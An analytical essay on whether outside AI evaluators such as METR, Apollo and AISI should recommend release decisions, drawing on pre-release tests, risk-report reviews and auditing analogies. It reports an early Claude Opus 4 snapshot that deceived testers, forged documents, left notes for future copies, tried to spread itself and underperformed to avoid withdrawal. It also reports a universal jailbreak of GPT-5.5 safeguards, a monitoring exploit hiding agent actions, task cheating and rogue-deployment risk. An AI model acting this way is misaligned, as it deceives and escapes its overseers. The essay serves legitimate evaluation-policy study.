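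Evaluators know least about benefits. A company knows its customers and what they will pay for, but it also counts its own revenue as a benefit, and the public has no reason to weigh that revenue as heavily. The company's better information makes it worth consulting, but doesn't necessarily mean others should accept its judgment of whether the benefits justify the risk.

How much an evaluator needs to know also depends on the recommendation. Recommending against a model's release requires a view of everything the public would lose, while recommending that a jailbreak be fixed before release requires only a rough idea of how much work the repair would take and how much the delay would matter. The argument that evaluators lack information therefore counts mainly against broad recommendations.

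### Verdicts as seals of approval

After METR ran early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, some people mistook it for an auditor overseeing the companies, even though it had not given any verdict. METR clarified that it should not be considered to have "audited" either model. The work was an informal pilot or a research collaboration under confidentiality agreements, so METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the tests to inform a release decision.

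METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a specific task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version had improved in ways relevant to the earlier versions' limitations, and that more experiments were needed to judge its risks reliably.

If an evaluator had declared GPT-4 safe to release on this basis, OpenAI could have quoted the verdict at the launch, and few readers would have learned how little the testers had seen. The company usually controls evaluators' access too. AISI, for example, gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A company can therefore limit what evaluators see and still benefit from their reputation. It can also change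 the model after the verdict. If evaluators refuse to give favourable verdicts, the company at least has none to quote.

METR's experience also shows the limit of this defence, because the misunderstanding arose from its association with the companies, even though METR had made no recommendation. A company can announce that a respected evaluator has tested its model, and many people will assume that the model passed. An evaluator free to publicly advise against release would be harder to use this way. The best protection against false reassurance is probably the right to publish, together with a plain account of the access the testers had, and a rule against recommendations provides neither.

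METR has since taken on more of the work it once said it was not doing. It published summaries of its independent pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and it reviews sections of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025, METR also described recommendations it had made to OpenAI about how OpenAI ran its safety experiments on gpt-oss. An outside tester can judge how such experiments are run without deciding whether the model should be released.

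### One finding, many users

AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, as The Indian Express reports. People could use the results to make different decisions. Anthropic had to decide who should have access. A hospital might use the same results to decide how quickly to install security updates, and a minister to decide how much to spend on cyber defence. Advice to Anthropic about a release would not settle the hospital's decision or the minister's.

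A finding is useful to readers with different aims and budgets because it does not assume either. The UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes the Trends Report as a "shared evidence base" for government, industry and researchers. The argument is strongest when the users disagree. A minister who wants rapid growth and one who wants tighter regulation can both use a measured success rate, but they are unlikely to accept the same recommendation.

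Readers who reject an evaluator's recommendation may come to distrust the finding as well. If they don't, the evaluator can publish both, with the recommendation in a separate section, and those readers will still have the finding.

Having many users for the findings also helps little when only one of them can withhold the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and a public body assess safety differently. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, calls for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that these could include a power for regulators to block releases that appear unsafe.

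Under the present voluntary system, an evaluator that reports only findings leaves the judgment about release to the company. This is an objection to the voluntary system more than to reporting findings only. If a regulator could block a release, the evaluator could give it the findings and leave the judgment to its officials.

### How to report a finding

Evaluators who make no recommendation depend entirely on readers understanding their results. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for an international network of government evaluators, sets out what they should disclose:

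- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent;
- the method, including how the evaluator scored the answers;
- the exact version and settings of the model;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- any conflict of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

The guidance illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Evaluators should withhold some things from the public, such as jailbreak methods that criminals could copy and test questions that developers could train on, though developers may need the details of a vulnerability to fix it. The guidance is meant to make results useful for deployment decisions, but it does not call for evaluators to recommend a decision.

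Evaluators who publish all their data must still decide what the headline should be. METR (2025) described this problem after a trial in which experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Hurried readers given only the data will draw their own conclusions, often bad ones, but if evaluators choose the conclusion, any error in their view of AI will distort the message. METR had already seen many people take its earlier results on the length of tasks AI can complete to cover all tasks, when they covered only software tasks that a computer can score.

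METR considered using "Developers Overestimate Speedup" as the heading of its main chart. It had stronger evidence for this claim than for the slowdown, and expected the claim to hold in more settings. But the slowdown was a real result, and playing it down might also have suited METR's views, since many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared. METR therefore put the slowdown in the heading and added details about the developers and their projects to discourage readers from generalising too far.

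Evaluators who report only findings can still make some value judgments, but they have to avoid choosing a headline for its effect. METR thinks there can be a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication, but it generally puts accuracy first, "even when that means giving up opportunities to have more influence".

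## The case for recommending decisions

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. This is the clearest published case of an outside evaluator recommending against the use of a particular model. People who want more such advice can also cite OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 a year later, when AISI found a serious weakness but could not check the fix.

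### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its safety tests, and published the results in a model's system card in May 2025. Apollo tested a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. It looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, and for the ability to carry out sabotage. Most of the tests used a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". The settings were invented, with company names such as SocialMedia Co.

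Apollo reported that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The model sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write programs that spread from computer to computer. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. Neither Apollo's summary nor Anthropic's commentary gives the rate of any of these behaviours.

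Some of the results were reassuring. The snapshot was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models, its schemes would probably have failed in practice, and Apollo did not think it capable of causing a catastrophe. But it schemed so often that Apollo wrote "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". A reader who had only the findings could easily have decided in favor of deployment.

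Anthropic called the increase since its previous model "highly concerning" but could partly explain it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. In simulations, when told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identities. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and, because it did not think the omission was the sole cause, changed the training in several other ways. In one test, the model had to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the released version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

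Anthropic released the model without test results from Apollo on the final version. Anthropic judged from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it strange not to hire Apollo again, but considered companies that neither admitted such risks nor reduced them far worse. A second round of tests could have revealed smaller flaws that a large one might have hidden. The snapshot deceived people mainly because its prompt invited it to, which would have made it hard for Apollo to spot deception with any other cause.

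Apollo examined Claude Opus 4 again later that year, in joint work with OpenAI on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists Opus 4 among the models that behaved problematically, along with two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This loosely fits Anthropic's estimate, but Apollo and OpenAI had built new tests for the project.

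It is hard to tell whether the advice changed anything. Anthropic repaired the main flaw before release, as Apollo would have wanted, but it would probably have done so anyway, since by its own account it had already seen most of the same behaviour. It did not say there when Apollo gave the advice or whether employees were using the snapshot at the time. Apollo Research has since proposed that outsiders follow a model through training and examine how the developer responds to warning signs, which would supply some of the missing evidence. The case does show that an evaluator under contract can advise against deployment and that a company may publish the advice. It also shows that such advice can go out of date quickly, since by launch day Apollo's opinion applied to a version that Anthropic was not releasing.

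The tests themselves are open to dispute. Anthropic thought the tests' artificial elements left the absolute level of risk uncertain. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an argument over an AISI paper that criticised research on scheming. Some researchers replied that the criticism did not apply to all such work. Anyone who doubts these tests has reason to doubt advice based on them.

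### GPT-5.5 and the repair that AISI could not check

AISI tested GPT-5.5's abilities and safeguards before OpenAI released it in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had also completed that attack, and Anthropic had kept it from the public. OpenAI, however, planned a general release, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users and on a vetting programme for security professionals who needed fuller access.

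AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted on its own. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem. AISI therefore could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

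OpenAI also ran separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards, and it reported that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified. This shows that the safeguards stopped known attacks, but not that they would stop a new one. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient.

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe. He objected that AISI, the independent body best placed to judge, had been unable to do so, and that OpenAI could have ignored its judgment anyway. Hashim did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might hold and that OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts, but concluded that no developer should be the one to decide whether a release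 is safe.

AISI could have publicly advised OpenAI to wait until AISI had tested the final configuration. To give that advice, it would have needed only a rough idea of the downsides of a short delay, not an opinion on whether GPT-5.5 was safe. The advice could not have replaced the missing test, but if OpenAI had gone ahead, the public would have known that it had done so against advice. As it was, OpenAI disclosed the failed check in one sentence of a very long document.

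METR's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 ended the same way. METR ran the test with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published in October. Evaluators who consider their job finished once they have reported a flaw will often not assess the repair, and the quality of the repair may matter more to a release decision than the original flaw.

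### Who understands the results

The people who ran a test usually know best how much its results show. In one test, for example, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on a set of questions, to see whether it would hide its ability. The model scored 99.6%, so it apparently hid nothing. But in 52% of these samples it gave clear signs of suspecting an evaluation, compared with none when it had no reason to do badly, so it may have answered honestly because it recognised the test. An executive or minister who saw only the score would feel more reassured than the result justifies.

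This is a good argument for careful interpretation, but Apollo explained the difficulty without saying what OpenAI should do. Overall, it concluded that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming than in the older models it used for comparison. That conclusion is a judgment about risk, but it leaves readers to decide whether the older models were safe enough.

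Companies are supposed to take that last step when they decide on a release, but they seldom explain how. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though the models often score highly on tests of dangerous abilities. If evaluators also decline to explain what the scores imply for a release, the public has only the company's opinion.

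Evaluators who know their results well also know how little those results prove. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, evaluators may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about models that can tell when they are being tested. An evaluator who faces this problem can still recommend more testing before a decision.

### Silence as approval

If people take an evaluator's silence about a release as approval, the evaluator has a reason to say what it thinks of the release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, writes that third-party assessments can help build confidence in safety claims, and AISI counts public confidence among the benefits of independent evaluation.

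A simple calculation shows how misleading silence can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is unsafe to release. An evaluator with enough time objects to 80% of the unsafe models and, by mistake, to 5% of the safe ones. If it raises no objection, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Now suppose the evaluator runs out of time on half the models and never objects to those. A model it doesn't object to then has about a 6.4% chance of being unsafe. Readers who assume the evaluator always finishes will underestimate that chance by almost two-thirds.

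An evaluator can avoid this by always giving one of three answers: it objects to the release, it does not object, or it could not judge. In the example, readers would then know whether the risk had fallen to 2.3% or was still 10%. AISI would have answered that it could not judge the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. This answer describes the evidence and recommends nothing, so even an evaluator that never gives advice could say when it could not judge.

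### The duty to speak

An evaluator may also have a moral duty to give advice. Someone who foresees serious harm to others, knows something they don't, and can easily warn them normally ought to do so. This applies especially to evaluators, because they have taken on the job of looking for such dangers. Testers who believe a release will probably lead to deaths but publish only a success rate leave out their most important conclusion.

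The nearest precedent for a duty to warn is a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn about risks. They wanted an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, as quoted in Yeni Akit's *OpenAI ve Google DeepMind'dan yapay zeka uyarısı! Açık mektup yayımladılar*. Until such a channel existed, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public, though they accepted that nobody should reveal confidential information unnecessarily. A right to warn is less than a duty, but the two are connected because an evaluator who has signed a contract forbidding disclosure cannot easily carry out a duty to speak.

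A critic can answer that a risk judgment is enough to fulfil the duty, since someone who tells swimmers that there is a shark in the bay does not also have to advise them to get out. But the swimmers are the ones in danger and can be trusted to care. When a company hears that its model will probably help criminals break into hospitals, most of the harm will fall on strangers, and the company can accept the risk on their behalf. Kent thought a warning was complete only when somebody had acted on it, and an evaluator who agrees has reason to say what the company should do.

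The duty applies only to harm the evaluator actually foresees. It doesn't cover Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 very well, because Apollo did not expect that snapshot to cause a catastrophe. And if evaluators raised the alarm over every worrying result, people would soon discount their warnings, as happened to Kent's analysts.

### AI companies compared with policymakers

Intelligence analysts leave decisions to policymakers who answer to voters, understand the downsides and pursue goals on the country's behalf. This is much less true of AI companies.

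When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive decided which level of safeguards the model needed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, had oversight. This is more supervision than many companies have, but the public didn't elect any of these people and cannot remove them.

The company also profits from releasing the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's two new models beat OpenAI's latest on a software engineering benchmark, and Google's trailed. Anthropic could have lost that lead if it had delayed the release for long. Politicians also gain from their decisions, but a president whose policy ends in disaster can lose the next election over it.

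The effect of the profit motive can be put as a comparison. Let G be the company's gain from releasing now rather than later, H the expected harm to everyone, and s the share of that harm that the company will itself pay for, in lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputation. A company that looks only at its own interests releases if

G > s × H

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company gains $200 million from releasing a model, the expected harm is $1 billion and the company would bear 5% of it. The company compares its $200 million gain with its $50 million share of the harm and releases the model. If the benefit to everyone, including the company, is $600 million, the public would be better off waiting. The company values each outcome for itself, whereas Kendall's official did so on the country's behalf.

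The company in this example can understand and accept every finding and still make a decision that is bad for the public, so clearer findings would not help. Public advice might help if it raised s, the company's share of the harm. A company that had ignored a published recommendation would probably face more blame after a disaster. If s rose to 25%, the company would compare $200 million with $250 million and wait. Finding out whether evaluators have this effect on real companies would take evidence beyond this arithmetic.

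Companies don't always act this narrowly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, mainly against biological misuse, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them. A president can also misjudge the public interest, but the American system gives the public some means of correcting a president, while a company's restraint depends largely on the people who run it.

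### A regulator instead

These arguments show that a company is a poor substitute for an elected government, but not that evaluators should take the government's place. Nobody elected Apollo either, and Anthropic had hired it. If the problem is that the decision-maker does not represent the public, the obvious remedy is a public regulator that receives the findings and makes the decision itself. Hashim's complaint about GPT-5.5 also supports this remedy, since he objected to companies making the decision at all.

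*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a rule that such a regulator could apply. Developers would have to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, for example that they had considered every important threat and drawn out the model's full abilities. Development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or the developer could not justify the assumptions. A regulator that treated working safeguards as one of these assumptions could have held back GPT-5.5 until someone had verified them, and AISI would only have had to report that it could not verify them.

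The reply is convincing wherever a regulator with such powers exists. NPR reported in September 2026 that six leading AI companies had signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with independent evaluators, but that the steps were voluntary and the US government planned no regulation for now. British ministers have no power to halt a release either. The company therefore currently decides, and the practical question is whether it should hear an independent opinion first. An evaluator needs less of a democratic mandate to give that opinion than to make the decision, because the company can reject the opinion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators working inside companies may not achieve much if their findings "carry little weight in actual decisions".

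Evaluators would have less need to press their advice on a regulator than on a company, because a regulator would not share the company's profit motive and would have to answer for ignoring a warning. But its officials would find the results as hard to interpret as anyone else would. An official who saw that GPT-5.5 had scored 99.6%, and had shown signs of recognising the test about half the time, might still want to ask Apollo what it would do.

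## Arrangements between a finding and a recommendation

Several arrangements let evaluators influence a decision without recommending one. A company or regulator can decide in advance what action a given test result will require. A company can state a safety claim for the evaluator to check. Or the evaluator can describe several courses of action and the likely results of each. Someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and the arrangements differ in who does so.

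### Lines agreed in advance

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place before anyone uses it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. His main example concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. With an evaluator added at the third step, it works like this:

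1. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability. In the example, the model can advise malicious people so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
2. The same body fixes the safeguards. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse.
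3. An evaluator tests the model and says whether it has the capability.
4. If it does, and the developer cannot provide both safeguards, the developer does not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development once a model showed signs of approaching the tripwire.

Under an if-then commitment, the evaluator reports whether a threshold has been crossed, and the rule determines the decision. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept such a rule. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, argued that sceptics have no reason to object, because the rule imposes no burden if dangerous capabilities never arrive. Painter, then METR's policy director, had also seen companies put more staff and money into security once they realised that missing safeguards could delay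 their next model.

The evaluator in this example recommends nothing, but whoever wrote the first two steps has made a general recommendation. That person had to weigh the benefits of release against the harm, including the consequences of drawing the line too high or too low. Evaluators sometimes help write these steps. METR developed the original proposal with outside advisers, and Painter said that METR helps many companies write their policies. If METR tests a model against a line it helped to draw, it gave its advice before anyone knew which model would cross that line. This makes favouritism harder, but METR cannot claim to have had no part in the decision.

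A vague threshold also leaves the judgment to the evaluator. A "substantial chance" of building a weapon could mean 10% or 50%, and an evaluator who picks between them after seeing the results is in effect deciding whether the model gets released.

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability, so Painter wanted developers to give models harder and harder tasks until they failed, rather than present exploratory tests as proof of safety. He also expected such tasks to become difficult to make. METR had built research tasks meant to take human experts eight hours, and language models did about as well on them as the humans in their first two hours.

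The safeguards can fail too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters to stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. An evaluator who checked only whether the model crossed the threshold would have missed it.

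### When the company can rewrite the rule

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

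Under the old rule, a pause depended on whether the model had the dangerous capability and whether the safeguards were missing. Under the new rule, it also depends on Anthropic's position in the race. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities, and sometimes its safeguards, but no test of a model shows how far ahead its developer is. The same finding could therefore lead to a pause one year but not the next if Anthropic's position had changed.

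A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone in a close race may lose ground to a less careful rival, leaving the world no safer. METR's original proposal allowed for this with an escape clause. As Painter described it, a developer that thought stopping would be worse than continuing could continue, but it would have to tell the authorities that the risk was already intolerably high, call for government intervention and be open with its staff and the public. In 2025 he thought these duties still needed working out.

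The objection is that a pause is least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Whether or not the change was right for Anthropic, it removed most of the commitment's value to evaluators, because a finding that the model had crossed the line no longer determined what would happen next.

Companies need a way to revise their rules. Some early policies set a threshold for models that could spread across the internet and pay for their own computing by fraud. Painter came to worry more about models that could automate AI research, because it would then be hard to put a limit on anything else they could do. A rule that nobody could change would not have covered this newer danger. But if the company alone can make changes, it can remove a threshold just as it starts to cost the company money. A regulator in charge of the rule would have less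 reason to remove it. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would let companies try out rules that governments could later enforce.

A company can also be stricter than its own rule, as Anthropic was with Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after the change. The stricter decision was welcome, but it means outsiders cannot use the rule to predict what Anthropic will do.

### Testing a company's claims

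In claim testing, the company states a safety claim and offers evidence, and the evaluator says whether the evidence supports it. Apollo Research put this at the centre of the principles for embedded evaluators that it published in September 2026. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. As described by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

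- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, so an evaluator who confirmed the clean record without examining the monitoring would have established very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten attempts subversion inside the company. A clean record lowers the chance that a given model has attempted it from 10% to about 1.1% if monitoring would catch 90% of those models, but only to about 8.2% if monitoring would catch 20% of them.

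A company that writes its own claims can choose easy ones. It could claim that its model passed every test the company ran, which could be true of a dangerous model if the tests were poor. Apollo reduced this problem by publishing, before the agreement, the four claims it thinks every safety case about scheming must make. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The evaluator therefore helped set the standard, much as METR did with if-then commitments.

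Unlike an if-then commitment, a claim does not specify what the developer will do in response to a finding. If Apollo finds that training rewarded subversion, OpenAI will still have to decide whether to retrain the model, restrict it or carry on. Testing a claim is further from making a recommendation than setting a threshold is, but only because it leaves the decision open.

A danger can also lie outside all the claims, since nobody can write a claim about a problem that nobody has thought of. Searching for such problems is therefore a useful supplement. METR will take this different approach at OpenAI, where it will set its own priorities within agreed limits on access. It will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

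### What METR disputed

METR has more experience testing claims than Apollo. It has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its own models is low. For each main claim, METR says whether Anthropic has given enough information, whether the reasoning is rigorous, and whether it agrees.

The series began with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025), in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that simple misaligned reasoning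 might be "instinctual" and so never written down where a monitor could read it. METR also rejected the idea that an easily jailbroken model must be bad at complex tasks.

Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. The review therefore improved the company's argument before the public saw it, but readers saw fewer of the original faults. In its later reviews, METR lists the issues it removed.

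By March 2026, METR had more serious doubts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them would reveal little. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though the checks were not identical.

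METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had shown very little about the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic's models had passed most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none thought so, but five had first given other answers, and Anthropic had then contacted them.

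METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely. Anthropic's report, from February 2026, had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research was very low. The review pointed out that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people could all have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%. The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use it to rule a capability level in or out, and a heading asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards low estimates. METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly said that the model fell short.

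The argument also had a larger gap, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Models that carried out all the experiments could speed up AI progress enormously even if people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing for this. Barnett and Thiergart say developers should have to justify the assumption that such proxies are valid.

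METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported, since the model's release, that the model had automated an important field of research. In March, METR had also been more confident because of weeks of public use without a major incident.

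The reviews provide limited evidence about release decisions. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, and METR agreed with the claims partly because of evidence that only a release could produce. An evaluator judging the same claims before the launch would have had less evidence and might well have disagreed.

METR's recommendations in these reviews were mostly about evidence and safeguards. It advised Anthropic to add a survey option for probabilities below 1%, and to extend monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. It did not say whether Anthropic should keep offering the model.

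### Conclusions without a company's claim

METR wrote its own conclusions when it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. It looked at the danger of a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, states that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, meaning hard for a company to find and shut down. METR expected highly robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

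These are risk judgments. METR gives no probability in this conclusion and does not say how much danger would be too much, so a company executive could infer from it that small rogue deployments are tolerable. The only recommendation METR attaches to the conclusion is that the whole industry should adopt periodic outside assessments.

Apollo Research compares new models with older ones, as it did with GPT-5.5. Its *Scheming research* gives the same kind of conclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Such a comparison can reveal a sudden increase in risk but can miss a gradual one. If risk rose 10% with each of ten successive models, no single increase might look substantial, but the tenth model would have about 2.6 times the original risk. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would avoid this problem.

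### The auditor's four opinions

Financial auditors have tested companies' claims for much longer than AI risk evaluators have. An auditor examines a company's accounts, which are claims about its finances, and gives one of four standard opinions on them. International Standard on Auditing 705 defines the three unfavourable opinions.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Nearest case in AI evaluation |
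|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in every important respect | METR on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated error or gap in the evidence, which is important but confined | METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
| Adverse | Errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading | None of METR's reviews described above |
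| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole | AISI on the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 |

The matches are loose, since METR also had reservations about the first report. Its May 2026 review doesn't fit any row, because METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the company's case for it. Auditing has a closer parallel outside the four opinions. Auditors of large American listed companies also give an opinion on the internal controls meant to keep the accounts accurate. A company can receive an unqualified opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its controls, if the auditor did enough extra work to confirm the figures. Evaluators could likewise give separate opinions on whether a model is as safe as the company says and on whether the company's own methods could have established that.

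A fixed set of opinions makes it harder to hide bad news in careful prose. The disclaimer also gives evaluators a standard way to report that they could not form an opinion.

Auditors judge accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI evaluators have no agreed definition of "very low" risk. Two evaluators could both endorse that phrase when one means a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 100,000. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported, but readers cannot tell from those words alone how large the increase was.

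The other advantage is that other parties set the consequences of the opinion, so the auditor doesn't have to recommend them. An auditor never tells investors to sell, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally refuses accounts that come with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, and lenders often require an unqualified opinion. A regulator could do the same for AI by requiring a favourable opinion from an independent evaluator before release. The evaluator's opinion would then work much like a go/no-go judgment, though the regulator would have chosen to give it that effect.

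### Options with their consequences

An evaluator can also help with a decision by describing the choices. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. called an adviser who does this an "honest broker", in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book about how scientists can take part in politics. He contrasted this role with three others:

- A **pure scientist** publishes research without thinking about who might use it. A researcher who designs a benchmark out of curiosity is an example.
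- A **science arbiter** answers factual questions that a decision-maker asks. AISI does this when it tests whether a model can attack a network.
- An **issue advocate** tries to narrow the choice to a favoured option. Apollo did so when it advised against deploying the early Claude Opus 4, although "advocate" sounds stronger than that advice was.

An honest broker expands, or at least clarifies, the decision-maker's options and lets them choose. A science arbiter also leaves the decision to others, but answers only the question asked. If a company asks whether its model is safe enough for general release, an arbiter would answer that question. A broker would add that the company could release the model to vetted users first, or wait two weeks for someone to check the safeguards.

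Pielke thought that experts need only supply facts when people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive and only needs to know where it is heading. When values conflict or the facts are in doubt, he thought experts should either advocate openly or act as brokers who lay out the options. Decisions about releasing powerful AI models usually involve such conflict or doubt. Pielke considered open advocacy a normal part of democracy but objected to "stealth" advocacy, where experts push a policy while claiming to report only the science.

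His model of an honest broker was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from the 1970s until Congress closed it in 1995. Its reports typically set out policy options and their likely effects without choosing among them.

An evaluator could give a company a similar list. In this illustration, all the numbers are invented:

| Option | Extra break-ins by criminals | Extra software flaws fixed by defenders |
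|---|---|---|
| General release | 600 | 900 |
| Release to vetted users | 60 | 500 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Which option is best depends on how many break-ins a decision-maker would accept to get one more flaw fixed. Call this number v. The net value of each option, measured in break-ins, is

general release: 900v − 600
vetted users: 500v − 60
no release: 0

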